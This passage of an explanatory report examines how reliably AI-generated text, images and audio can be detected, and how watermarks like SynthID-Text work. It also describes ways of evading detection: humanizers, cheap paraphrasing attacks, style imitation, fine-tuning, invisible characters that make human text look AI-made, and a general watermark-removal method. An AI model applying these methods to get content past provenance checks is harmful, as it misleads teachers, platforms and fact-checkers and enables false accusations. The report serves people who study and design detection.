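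If the university instead requires that no student face a false positive rate above 1%, the same detector can catch at most 6% of AI-made essays. The problem should be worse for a 500-word summary of an assigned article than for an essay about personal experience, because the summary leaves students and AI systems little room to differ.

Garland's figures are illustrations, and nobody has measured how many students write this much like AI. He argues that 5–20% is plausible at diverse universities, partly because early detectors wrongly flagged many essays by non-native English speakers. But those errors may have come from poor detectors. Schnell cites a later study of essays from the Graduate Record Examination, a US admissions test, in which purpose-built detectors separated human from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly and showed no bias against non-native writers. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*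 (2026) gives some support to the broader idea that people's writing varies a lot. It describes an earlier comparison in which human writers differed more from one another than from any of the language models. The inequality is a good reason to test error rates for different groups of students, but it cannot establish how large the problem is.

### Must better generators become undetectable?

None of these bounds gives the value of TV. The pessimistic argument is that it will keep falling. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) calls detection a "transient phenomenon", arguing that language models are trained to match human writing and will eventually come close enough to escape detection.

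The argument starts soundly. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of mostly human text. This reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how poorly the model's probabilities fit those of the text. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance (TV) is at most the square root of half this divergence, so TV approaches zero whenever the divergence does.

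But the divergence adds up over a text. To guarantee a TV of at most 0.1 in this way, the total divergence must be at most 0.02, an average of 0.00002 per word for a 1,000-word essay. A model can therefore match human writing very closely word by word and still be detectable over a whole essay.

More importantly, developers give the models that people use further training in following instructions, giving answers that people rate highly and reasoning correctly. None of this rewards a model for writing with the variety, or the mistakes, of the general public. Learning to solve harder physics problems does not make a chatbot write more like a physics student, and its flawless solutions may even make its text easier to detect.

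Several studies find that this further training moves models away from human writing:

- *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) compares how predictable human and AI-made stories are. Training models to follow instructions widened the gap in 18 to 20 of 22 comparisons.
- *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) finds that the model closest to human style overall was a base model, meaning one without this further training.
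- Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, find that commercial detectors judge most text from base models to be human, but not text from the same models after instruction training.

Despite the last finding, base models may still be detectable, since commercial detectors may have been trained on little of their output. In *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025), a detector trained on text from both base and further-trained models was 97.33% accurate on base-model text and made no errors on some of the further-trained versions. The test set was small, so the difference amounts to only a few texts.

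Detectors improve as well. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) found that text from the newest models was somewhat harder to classify, but it mattered more which generation of model did the detecting. None of these studies measures TV directly. A successful detector shows that TV is at least a certain size, but a detector can fail because it is poor, even when TV is large.

The pessimists have a better case when someone wants to avoid detection. AI-made text has no single distribution, because its style varies with the model, the prompt and any later editing. A user can ask for shorter sentences, supply samples of her own writing or train the model on other people's. *When Detection Fails* (2025) found that the best detectors recognised all the tweets that ordinary models wrote from a topic prompt, but accuracy fell by nearly 30 percentage points after a model was trained on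 human tweets. The training removed the model's usual style without making it more capable in general.

At a university, the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI-made essays could thus be high for students who paste in a chatbot's first answer and much lower for those who try to hide their use of AI. An average over all AI-made essays would obscure this difference, and a rule that relies on unaided detectors would mostly catch students who make little effort to avoid detection.

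Human writing is changing too, and people may pick up habits from the AI-made text they read every day. If the telltale phrase spreads from 1% to 6% of human posts while AI systems still use it in 11%, TV falls from 0.1 to 0.05 without any change to the AI. The false positive rate of a detector set up on older posts would also rise from 1% to 6%. Many people now write with AI, so it is often unclear whether a text belongs to the human or the AI distribution. Schnell gives the example of a writer who supplies the argument, has an AI system draft it and then rewrites every paragraph. A detector's error rates have no clear meaning until someone decides whether such a text counts as AI-made.

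Generators can therefore improve without becoming undetectable, and so far their developers' other goals have often made their output less like human writing. But this difference is a by-product of those goals and may not last. Tewari (2025) observes in *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* that nothing prevents AI output from coming arbitrarily close to natural content. Even new detection methods may have to assume that a difference remains. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) proposes a detector for images and assumes that the distributions of real and generated images differ by some minimum amount. A law that relies on detecting unmarked content depends on the same assumption for as long as it is in force.

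### Separating the distributions on purpose

Watermarking does not require this assumption. The provider changes the distribution of its system's output so that TV is large for anyone who has the key. The inequality still holds, but it no longer prevents accurate detection.

Suppose that before each word, a secret key splits the vocabulary at random into two halves, and the AI system picks from the favoured half 60% of the time. A person who doesn't know the key will pick from it about 50% of the time. In a 400-word essay, the AI will use about 240 favoured words and the person about 200. A detector that flags essays with 224 or more favoured words catches about 95% of the watermarked essays and wrongly flags about 1% of the human ones. The total variation distance (TV) between the two kinds of essay is at least the difference between those rates, or about 0.94.

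This separation doesn't depend on the AI writing badly or in a recognisable style, so, as Tewari notes, detection can remain stable as generators improve. It also helps the students in Garland's example, because a student who naturally writes like a chatbot still picks favoured words only about half the time. The key is unrelated to her habits, so the detector's operator can work out the false positive rate without knowing how she writes.

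Watermarking loses its advantage if editing brings the share of favoured words back towards 50%, and an impossibility theorem limits how much a watermark can withstand from a determined attacker.

A teacher can also get better evidence by talking to the student. Schnell compares this with Alan Turing's imitation game, in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person by asking questions. A detector has only the finished essay, but a teacher can ask why the student chose an example, change an assumption and follow up on a weak answer. The inequality applies to the whole conversation, but the teacher can choose questions that students who did the work are likely to answer differently from students who didn't. Nerves or poor spoken English can still make an honest student do badly, and a student who has carefully studied an AI-made essay may do well.

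## Measured error rates of detectors and people

Testers measure a detector's error rate by running it on content whose origin they know, and the results depend heavily on the medium. The best text detectors now almost never flag older human writing as AI-generated, and they catch nearly all text pasted straight from a chatbot. Most image detectors miss more than half of the fakes that circulate online.

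### How the detectors work

Many text detectors are classifiers, trained on examples of human and AI-made writing to tell them apart. Others use a language model to calculate how predictable each word is, and treat very predictable text as AI-made because language models tend to produce likely words. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes the commercial detector Pangram as a trained classifier. Its rival GPTZero relies on how predictable a text is and how much that predictability varies within it. People can also ask a general-purpose model such as Claude or Gemini whether AI wrote something.

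Most image detectors are trained classifiers too. Some check texture and noise for traces that generators leave, and others build on a general vision model. Audio detectors analyse the sound wave or its frequencies. Video detectors mostly examine faces, and many are built on the assumption that a fake video is fake throughout.

A detector learns whatever separates the AI-made examples in its training data from the human-made ones. If the AI-made examples all come from older generators, it may learn the words or noise patterns typical of those generators and classify output from a new generator that lacks them as human-made. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) tested this on 23 language model versions. The more two versions differed in vocabulary, the worse a detector trained on one did on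 the other.

### False accusations against human writers

The first detectors of chatbot text were poor. In January 2023, OpenAI released a classifier that caught 26% of AI-made text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. OpenAI withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy. The same year, Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English test, and the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays on average. People writing in a second language tend to use common words, which makes their text more predictable.

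How often a detector wrongly flags non-native writers depends on its design. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested several detectors on non-native academic writing from 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT. Some detectors wrongly flagged under 1% of these texts and others nearly 100%. The detectors that relied on simple word statistics did worst. Poor detectors therefore probably explain many of the early accusations.

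Commercial detectors did much better in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), which used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, novels, résumés and customer reviews. Average length ranged from about 80 words for Amazon reviews to about 970 for novel excerpts. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart to every passage. The table gives the range across genres and, for AI text, across models.

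| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | AI passages missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0–0.8% | 0–2% |
| Originality.ai | 0–2.2% | 0–4.5% |
| GPTZero | 0–2.4% | 0–7% |
| Free classifier trained on GPT-2 text | 31–78% | 0.5–51% |

These figures make the detectors look better than they are, because Jabarian and Imas chose each threshold using the same passages they tested. On a scale from 0 to 1, Pangram's threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. A university could not have known these thresholds in advance. With a single threshold of 0.5, Pangram still flagged no human passages and missed only 1–3% of AI text. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 0.1% of human passages but missed up to 37% of one model's text.

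The threshold matters even more for some free tools. According to *Who Writes What* (2025), Fast-DetectGPT, which measures how predictable a text is, wrongly flags 47% of human texts at a threshold of 0.25 and under 2% at 0.95. A vendor can therefore advertise a high detection rate measured at one threshold and a low false positive rate measured at another.

A sample of 1,992 human passages is too small to confirm a very low false positive rate, since one wrong flag would put the rate at 0.05%. Larger tests support a rate near or below 0.05% for Pangram. Nakajima and Mizuno submitted 5,000 scientific abstracts published between 2009 and 2018, and Pangram flagged one as AI-made. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a control period. Pangram's own figure, in the *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026),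 is 0.004%, or about one text in 24,000.

General-purpose models now detect AI-generated text about as well as specialized detectors. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave several such models a written instruction and one document at a time, without web access. The documents came from 24 datasets of essays, news, fiction, peer reviews and other writing. Of 9,687 human texts in English, the specialized detector Pangram 4.1 flagged none as AI-generated and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. Each caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts. One of the researchers works for Pangram Labs, but Nakajima and Mizuno, who have no such affiliation, found a similarly low false positive rate.

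In the earlier example of 1,000 essays, 10 of them AI-made, these rates would make only about 2% of accusations false, compared with about half at a false positive rate of 1%. This assumes the detector catches 97% of AI-made essays and wrongly flags 0.02% of the others.

That calculation assumes that today's students write like the people in the tests. Testers mostly use human text from before ChatGPT, because they can't be sure that a person wrote newer text. Desai and colleagues ran Gemini 4 Carbon on 812 recent news articles that Pangram had labelled human. It flagged 0.5% of them, and nobody can check which detector was right.

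The low rates also apply only to particular products. In June 2026, Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors on 495 passages by well-known authors from before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none as AI-generated, but Originality.ai flagged 19, including 10% of the fiction. Results can be much worse in languages that few developers train for. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) found that a free detector flagged 81% of human passages in Kazakh and tended to rate human text as more AI-like than AI text.

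### AI text that gets through

A detector with a low false positive rate may still miss a lot of AI text. Epoch AI had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro read five samples of an author's work and write a passage of about 500 words in the same style. Each model then wrote a second passage on the same topic from a short prompt, with no author to imitate. The three detectors missed at most 1% of the passages written from short prompts. They missed 10–18% of the style imitations, and about a quarter or more of those in scientific writing. Anyone with a few pages of their own old essays could use this method.

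Error rates also depend on the text's subject and language. *SnapJudge* (2026) tested Pangram on mathematics-heavy scientific text, with the threshold set to flag 0.1% of human passages. The next table compares Pangram's results, all at very low false positive rates.

| AI-made text | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompts (Epoch AI) | 0 of 495 | 100% |
| Imitation of an author's style (Epoch AI) | 0 of 495 | 90% |
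| Documents from 24 datasets (Desai and colleagues) | 0 of 9,687 | 97% |
| Languages other than English (*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*) | 2 of 20,100 | 71% |
| Mathematics-heavy text (*SnapJudge*) | 0.1%, by choice of threshold | 66% |
| Abstracts rewritten by GPT-5 (Nakajima and Mizuno) | 1 of 5,000 | 94% |
| Abstracts rewritten by Muse-Glimmer (Nakajima and Mizuno) | 1 of 5,000 | 20% |

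The tests used different versions of Pangram, and the human texts did not always match the AI texts in subject or language. Even so, the false positive rate barely changed between tests, while the detection rate ranged from 20% to 100%. A university that relies on Pangram will rarely accuse a student who used no AI, but it can't treat an unflagged essay as the student's own work.

Results for edited text are harder to interpret. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) found that after a language model made extremely minor changes to human writing, GPTZero flagged 65% of the texts, Pangram 43% and ZeroGPT 32%. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested newer detectors and found that Pangram flagged 64–80% of lightly edited abstracts and GPTZero 38–49%.

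Whether these flags are errors depends on what the university's rule counts as AI-made, and researchers disagree on the definition. Desai and colleagues count any text that has passed through a language model, including some in which only about 2% of the words changed. Pangram labels a text AI-assisted only after a certain amount of editing, so Desai and colleagues did not score it on such texts.

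Some detectors can also label a text "mixed". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on college application essays from before ChatGPT, and both rarely labelled an essay as AI-written. Counting "mixed" results as well and accepting less confident verdicts raised GPTZero's false positive rate about tenfold. An institution that punishes students for a "mixed" result therefore can't rely on the low false positive rates that vendors report for "AI" results.

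Heavier rewriting defeats many free detectors. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, another free tool, caught 91–94% of directly generated text at a 1% false positive rate. They caught only 15–31% of human text that a language model had rewritten.

Humanizers reword AI text to evade detection, and how well they work depends on the tool and the detector. When Jabarian and Imas ran their AI passages through StealthGPT, Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most genres. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, detectors caught fewer than 4% of humanized texts. A student who follows the rules and asks AI to correct her grammar may therefore be more likely to be flagged than one who has AI write the essay and then disguises it.

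Rewording can also cause detectors to falsely flag honest writers. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) set nine detectors to a 1% false positive rate on human texts and then altered the texts. Paraphrasing raised the rate to 14% for Binoculars and 20% for one version of Fast-DetectGPT. Inserting invisible characters raised it to 62% for Binoculars, so somebody with access to a human-written text could make it look AI-generated.

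### Images, video and audio

Detectors of images, video and audio have been less accurate outside the laboratory. The best-known evidence comes from *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 2024. Most came from social media or from users of TrueMedia.org, a free detection service popular with journalists. People already suspected these items were fake, so the collection contains many difficult cases, both real and AI-made.

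The open-source detectors had AUROCs close to 1 on the academic datasets their developers had used. Chandra and colleagues report that AUROCs fell on the new material by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, which left the detectors little better than guessing. The best commercial products were 78% accurate on video, 89% on audio and 82% on images. The 89% figure may be too high, because the researchers used commercial detectors to help label some of the recordings.

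Detectors were 31% less accurate on videos in which only some of the faces were fake. Retraining on similar material reduced this gap to 17%, but on videos in which something other than a face was altered, it widened the gap from 17% to 35%. Retrained audio detectors missed more fakes when there was background music, which people who make fakes often add. The study covers the generators of 2024 and doesn't give detection rates at a fixed low false positive rate.

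*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the newest image benchmark, tested 24 detectors on 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs of related subjects. Human reviewers checked the evidence of AI use in each of the 600 images, such as the creator's admission or the original photograph. On average, ten purpose-built visual detectors caught 28% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 12% of the photographs. Eight general-purpose models did better, averaging 52% and 6%.

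| Detector | Type | Photographs wrongly flagged | AI images caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | General-purpose model | 1.4% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | General-purpose model | 1.6% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General-purpose model | 1.7% | 41% |
| PE-518 | Visual detector | 1.7% | 23% |
| B-Free | Visual detector | 3.1% | 36% |
| FakeVLM | Specialised vision-language model | 50% | 67% |

The last row shows why a single accuracy figure can mislead. If real and AI images count equally, FakeVLM is 58% accurate and PE-518 is 61% accurate. But if a platform checked 1,000 pictures, 10 of them AI-made, FakeVLM would flag about 7 AI images and 490 real photographs, while PE-518 would flag about 2 AI images and 17 real photographs. Even Gemini, the most accurate detector in the test, would flag 6 AI images and about 16 real photographs, so most of its flags would be wrong.

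Small edits are the hardest to detect. The benchmark pairs 20 edited pictures with their originals, and on 17 of them most detectors accepted both versions as real. In one pair, AI removed two parked vehicles from a photograph, and the edited version served as false evidence that somebody had cleared a fire hazard. No detector both accepted that original and flagged its edited version.

Cropping out the surrounding post helped most visual detectors, raising their average detection rate by 5 percentage points, but it lowered the rate for general-purpose models by 13 points. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected a picture of a train because of a watermark from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, but accepted it once cropping had removed the watermark. General-purpose models also use information about events. A model might flag the picture of the two footballers because they never met, even if the pixels look perfect.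 This makes the models useful to fact-checkers, but it won't help with an unknown person's fake receipt.

Saving and resharing a picture can destroy the traces that detectors rely on. For *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (2026), Zhang, Yu and colleagues made images of natural scenes, documents and web pages with two recent generators, GPT Image2 and Nano Banana2. They shrank, recompressed and slightly blurred all the images to imitate online sharing. Four recent detectors were about 91–98% accurate on older benchmarks but 57–83% accurate on these images.

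The study doesn't separate the effect of new generators from that of compression and blur. But one of the detectors, PGC, wrongly flagged 81% of the real photographs of natural scenes, compared with only 15% of photographs in the test by Yu and colleagues. New generators can't explain errors on real photographs, so image processing probably explains part of the fall. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites another benchmark in which simple changes in quality defeated most open-source detectors.

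### How well people do

People without tools do only slightly better than guessing, which is right 50% of the time when half of the items are fake. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 56 papers on human detection of AI-made images, video, audio and text, Diel and colleagues found an average accuracy of about 56%, with a margin of error that included 50%. In a 2025 online quiz run by Microsoft, more than 12,500 people judged images and were right 62% of the time.

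*Is this real?* summarises earlier experiments in which people scored between chance and 65% on still pictures of faces, and between 58% and 89% on video. In several of the face experiments, participants judged AI-made faces more real than photographs, and in some they overestimated their ability.

In *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes* (2023), people misjudged about a quarter of speech clips. Hearing examples of fakes beforehand barely helped. Averaging many people's judgments of each clip raised the AUROC from about 0.74 to about 0.95. Detectors made no errors on the kind of speech they had been trained on. On unfamiliar speech, their AUROC was 0.25, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing, because they often judged real voices to be fake.

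Experience may help more with text. Jabarian and Imas cite research in which people who knew AI writing well identified it accurately, but they doubt that enough such people exist to check everything. A teacher who often uses chatbots may therefore notice an AI-written essay. However, few studies report how often people accuse honest writers at a fixed threshold, so human judgment is hard to compare with a detector's.

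### Retraining as generators change

Nakajima and Mizuno provide the clearest evidence on how detectors perform when a new language model appears. They used 23 versions of models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, released between June 2023 and August 2026, to rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts. They then trained detectors on the rewrites and set each one to flag 1% of human-written abstracts. A detector typically caught 99.9% of the rewrites by the version it was trained on.

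Students and researchers can use a new model before anyone has trained a detector on it. When trained only on a company's earlier versions, the detectors caught at least 85% of the rewrites by each of 18 out of 20 new versions. They caught 27% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 4% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model, although they had caught over 99% of those by the Meta version just before it. Detection accuracy can therefore stay high through several releases and then drop sharply when a model's vocabulary changes, rather than declining gradually as models improve.

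Training on every model improves detection but still leaves errors. Nakajima and Mizuno first ran 23 detectors, each trained on one model version, and flagged an abstract if any detector did. This caught almost all the AI rewrites but wrongly flagged 12% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on examples from all 23 versions wrongly flagged only 0.8%, but it missed a third of the rewrites by Muse-Glimmer. Old models matter too, since people still use them and their text stays in circulation. Detectors trained on three of OpenAI's latest models caught almost none of the rewrites by GPT-4.

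The best detectors of AI text have improved since 2023, though with sudden setbacks. Overall, Pangram missed no more rewrites by newer models than by older ones, although it failed against Muse-Glimmer. General-purpose models have also become much better at detecting AI text. On a smaller sample, Desai and colleagues found that accuracy at recognising AI prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2 in 2026.

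Retraining works for other media too, though less reliably. On *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, it raised the best open-source AUROC to 0.92 for audio and 0.82 for video, but only to 0.73 for images. Zhang and colleagues trained a new detector on half of their pictures, and it was 88–96% accurate on the other half, but both halves came from the same two generators and went through the same processing. Yu and colleagues tested visual detectors on images that had circulated online, and none detected more than 38% of them, although one had averaged 95% accuracy on older benchmarks. Image detectors therefore still perform worse in actual use than in the laboratory, and the tests don't show whether that gap is growing.

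Test results go out of date quickly because both generators and detectors keep changing. Nakajima and Mizuno recommend retesting a detector after every new model release and including older models each time. On 30 September 2026, before Nakajima and Mizuno published their results, Pangram retired the version they had tested.

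## How watermarks work, and how they are lost or forged

A watermark detector doesn't need retraining for every new language model, because the provider can keep using the same pattern. But the pattern is good evidence only if it survives changes to the content and nobody else can produce it. In tests, attackers have both removed and forged watermarks.

### Choosing words with a secret key

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a random number determines which one comes next. After "The weather today was cold and", it might give "grey" 60% and "overcast" 40%. A text watermark replaces the random number with one computed from a secret key and the last few tokens. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can later recompute the numbers and check whether the text fits them, without needing the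 prompt or the language model.

The detector for a two-list watermark like the one described earlier counts the tokens that come from the favoured half of the vocabulary. In 200 tokens of unmarked text, about 100 will match by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7. A passage with 128 matches scores (128 − 100) / 7, or about 4 standard deviations above the chance average. About one in 20,000 unmarked passages scores this high.

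The score depends on how often the system had a real choice of token. In the table, the system picks a favoured token 64% of the time when it has a choice, and all other tokens are favoured 50% of the time.

| Passage | Tokens | Matches expected by chance | Matches found | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice throughout | 200 | 100 | 128 | 4.0 |
| Short text, free choice throughout | 50 | 25 | 32 | 2.0 |
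| Factual text, no choice for half the tokens | 200 | 100 | 114 | 2.0 |
| Student's own text, 10 tokens chosen by AI | 200 | 100 | 101 | 0.2 |

About 3% of unmarked passages score 2 or more, so a teacher could not fairly accuse anyone based on the second or third row. The score grows with the square root of the length, so the factual text would need about 800 tokens to reach 4. The text in the last row is indistinguishable from unmarked text.

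### SynthID-Text and Claude's version of it

Favouring one list makes the system use some words more often than it otherwise would, which can harm the writing. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method that largely avoids this. It chooses each token through a small knockout tournament.

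In a three-round tournament, the key and the previous four tokens determine three scores, each 0 or 1, for every token in the vocabulary. The system draws eight candidates using the model's probabilities, so the same token may appear several times. It pairs the candidates at random, and the one with the higher first score in each pair advances, with ties broken at random. The remaining four compete on the second score and the last two on the third, and the winner becomes the next token. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds in their experiments.

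A single round with two candidates shows why this leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average. Suppose again that "grey" has a probability of 60% and "overcast" 40%. If the key gives "overcast" a 1 and "grey" a 0, "grey" wins only when both candidates are "grey", which happens 36% of the time. If the scores are reversed, "grey" wins 84% of the time. If the scores are equal, which happens half the time, it wins 60% of the time. The overall average is 60%, the same as without a watermark.

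The winning word still scores 1 in 62% of cases, compared with 50% for a word that a person chose. The detector measures this surplus by averaging the scores over all tokens and rounds. If the model had been 99% sure of "grey", the winning word would have scored 1 in only 50.5% of cases. Each round adds evidence but uses up some of the available randomness, so later rounds add less. Letting more than two candidates compete in each match would strengthen the mark but would also change the model's probabilities.

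This dependence on randomness could make watermarks harder to detect as models improve. According to Dathathri and colleagues, larger or more advanced models tend to choose the next token less randomly, and training on human feedback can reduce the randomness further. A provider may then need longer passages to detect its watermark with the same confidence.

Google tested whether users would notice the watermark by applying it to a random share of its Gemini chatbot's answers and comparing users' ratings. Across about 20 million marked and unmarked answers, the thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. Raters who compared marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side also found no significant difference in quality. Google has since applied the watermark throughout the chatbot.

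In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text. It adds no hidden characters and carries no information about the user. The watermark has no effect where only one word is right, such as "Mathematica" after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia". Code contains many such forced choices, although its comments can carry the mark. Anthropic notes that six older Claude models may also fail to mark their text reliably if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly they choose words.

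Proofreading also leaves little room for the watermark. When Claude corrects a student's grammar, it copies nearly every word, so the mark can exist only in the corrections. These may be too few to detect, so a detector is less likely to flag a student who asked only for a grammar check than one who asked Claude to rewrite clumsy sentences. A translation carries the full watermark because Claude chooses every word.

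The way a provider turns scores into a verdict also affects its control over false positives. SynthID-Text's designers proposed a detector that learns from examples of marked and unmarked text and estimates the probability that a text is watermarked. *TextSeal* (2026), which presents a rival watermark, avoids this detector because the results depend on the examples used to train it. It instead uses a standardised score like the one in the table, which lets the operator control the false positive rate. *TextSeal* calls such control essential for legal use, where a false positive may amount to a wrongful accusation.

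### Marks in images

Images offer more room for a watermark because people don't notice small changes spread over many pixels. Some methods build the mark into the generation process, for example by placing it in the random noise the generator starts from. Google's *SynthID-Image* adds the mark to the finished picture. One neural network, the encoder, slightly changes the pixels, and another, the decoder, detects the changes. Google trains the two together, limiting how visible the changes may be and distorting the pictures so that the decoder learns to detect the mark in altered copies. The method doesn't depend on any particular generator, so one detector can serve them all. By October 2025 Google had used it to mark more than ten billion images and video frames.

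The mark can also hold a short message, such as which system made the picture. A longer message or a sturdier mark generally requires changing the picture more visibly. Google tested a 136-bit version on 10,000 photographs, which it altered in 30 everyday ways, including cropping, compression and filters. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, Google's detector found 99.98% of the marks, compared with 90.6% for the best competing method. Google's detector found 98% after the harshest combinations of changes. These are Google's own results, and they cover only ordinary handling.

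A text watermark detector can calculate how often unmarked writing will match the key by chance, but an image watermark decoder is a neural network, and no formula gives its false positive rate. *SynthID-Image* warns that theoretical estimates of this rate can mislead, and sets its detection threshold using real unmarked pictures. Confirming a rate below one in 100,000 would require testing about 300,000 such pictures and finding no false positives.

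The mark can survive being posted on social media, where signed metadata often disappears. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) examined 200 images from X that OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 had made. X had removed the metadata from all of them, but OpenAI's checker still found a SynthID watermark in 36. It found none in 200 real photographs. The result is weak evidence of how often the mark survives, because OpenAI was still introducing the watermark at the time and most of the other 164 images probably never had one.

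### Fingerprints and logs

If somebody removes the watermark from the picture of the two footballers, the provider may still recognise the picture by its fingerprint, which remains in the company's database. But the larger the database, the more often an unrelated picture will match something in it. Suppose two unrelated pictures have a one in ten billion chance of matching, and the comparisons are independent. A database of ten million fingerprints would wrongly match 0.1% of the real photographs that people submit, and a database of ten billion would wrongly match 63%. Google's researchers conclude that a provider needs rules on how long to keep fingerprints, which also limits storage costs. Once the provider deletes a fingerprint, it can no longer recognise the picture this way.

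Text logs are more intrusive because, to recognise any essay its chatbot has written, a company must record everything the chatbot writes, including answers about users' illnesses and legal problems. The company could store only a hash of each answer, but then changing one word would prevent a match. Fingerprints that tolerate editing reveal more about the text. Logs can be used to recognise some factual passages that are too predictable to watermark, but they will also produce matches for people who wrote the same sentence independently.

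Logging works best as a second check. *SynthID-Image* suggests that a provider worried about forgery could accept a picture as its own only if it finds both the right watermark and a matching fingerprint in its logs. A forger would then have to imitate the watermark on a picture that resembles one the provider made.

### Can a watermark be impossible to remove?

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark strong if nobody with realistic computing power can remove it without seriously damaging the content. A weak watermark only has to survive a specified set of changes. (This is a different Zhang from the one behind the image benchmark.) They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

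- The attacker can judge quality, for example by telling whether an altered essay is as good an answer as the original.
- The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and enough of these changes can lead from one good essay to almost any other.

The proof assumes a low false positive rate, which means that for a randomly chosen key, only a tiny share of all possible good essays count as marked. The attacker starts with a marked essay and makes a long series of small changes, keeping only those that preserve quality. Eventually the essay depends so little on the original that it is effectively a random good essay. Because the false positive rate is low, the detector will rarely flag it, about as rarely as it flags an honest student's work.

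The attacker needs neither the key nor access to the detector, and can change the essay's meaning as long as the new version would earn the same grade.

The first assumption is plausible for text, since language models can already grade essays, and it becomes safer as they improve. The second is harder to check, because small changes might not connect all the good answers. Zhang and colleagues reply that if a question has only one good answer, nobody can watermark it. This shows that questions whose answers can be watermarked have many good answers, but the attacker also needs to be able to get from one to another through small changes.

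Even if both assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't imply that a particular watermark is easy to remove. It also doesn't cover a student who pastes in a chatbot's answer and changes a few words. Golowich and Moitra (2024) designed a text watermark that survives a fixed share of token insertions, deletions and replacements, even if an adversary chooses the edits. Their result is consistent with the theorem because the theorem's attacker may change as much as necessary.

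*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) proves that, without the key, nobody with realistic computing power can distinguish its watermarked system from the original, even after sending many prompts of their choice. The proof assumes, as is standard in cryptography, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The system writes normally until it has made enough random choices, then uses the words written so far and the key to determine the rest of the text.

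A watermark cannot be hidden without enough randomness in the model's answers. If a model has only a thousand likely answers to a question, somebody could ask it many thousands of times and notice that the watermark has made some answers more common. Each random choice between two equally likely words doubles the number of possible answers, so after a hundred such choices there are far too many to compare this way.

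A provider can add an undetectable watermark without making its product worse, but users can still remove it. Christ and colleagues prove that a user with sufficiently flexible access can always get unmarked text by making a very large number of queries. At GPT-4's 2023 prices, getting an unmarked 8,000-token answer this way would have cost about $960, compared with $0.48 for a normal answer of that length. The cost grows roughly with the square of the length, so an unmarked 1,000-word essay would have cost about $27.

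SynthID-Text offers a weaker guarantee. It preserves the model's probabilities within one answer but slightly reduces the variety across many answers. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) used statistical tests to detect the watermark in an open model without the key. Knowing that a watermark exists isn't enough for an attacker to identify which words carry it.

### How removal works out in tests

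Paraphrasing can remove a text watermark far more cheaply than the method in that proof. Search Engine Journal reports that a team presenting at ICML 2025, a machine learning conference, used paraphrasing to remove seven recent text watermarks with almost complete success. Paraphrasing cost the team $0.88 per million tokens, or about a tenth of a cent for a 1,000-word essay. The team did not test Claude's watermark.

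In 2023, Zhang and colleagues tested their general method for removing watermarks on news text from Llama 2, an open model from Meta, using three watermarks. The average detection scores, which had ranged from 3.5 to 8.2, fell to between 0.7 and 1.6, low enough to pass as unmarked. GPT-4 compared the altered texts with the originals on a scale from −1, strongly preferring the original, to +1. The averages were between −0.09 and −0.07, a small loss of quality. However, these averages cover only the texts from which the method had removed the mark, and the watermarks were early research designs.

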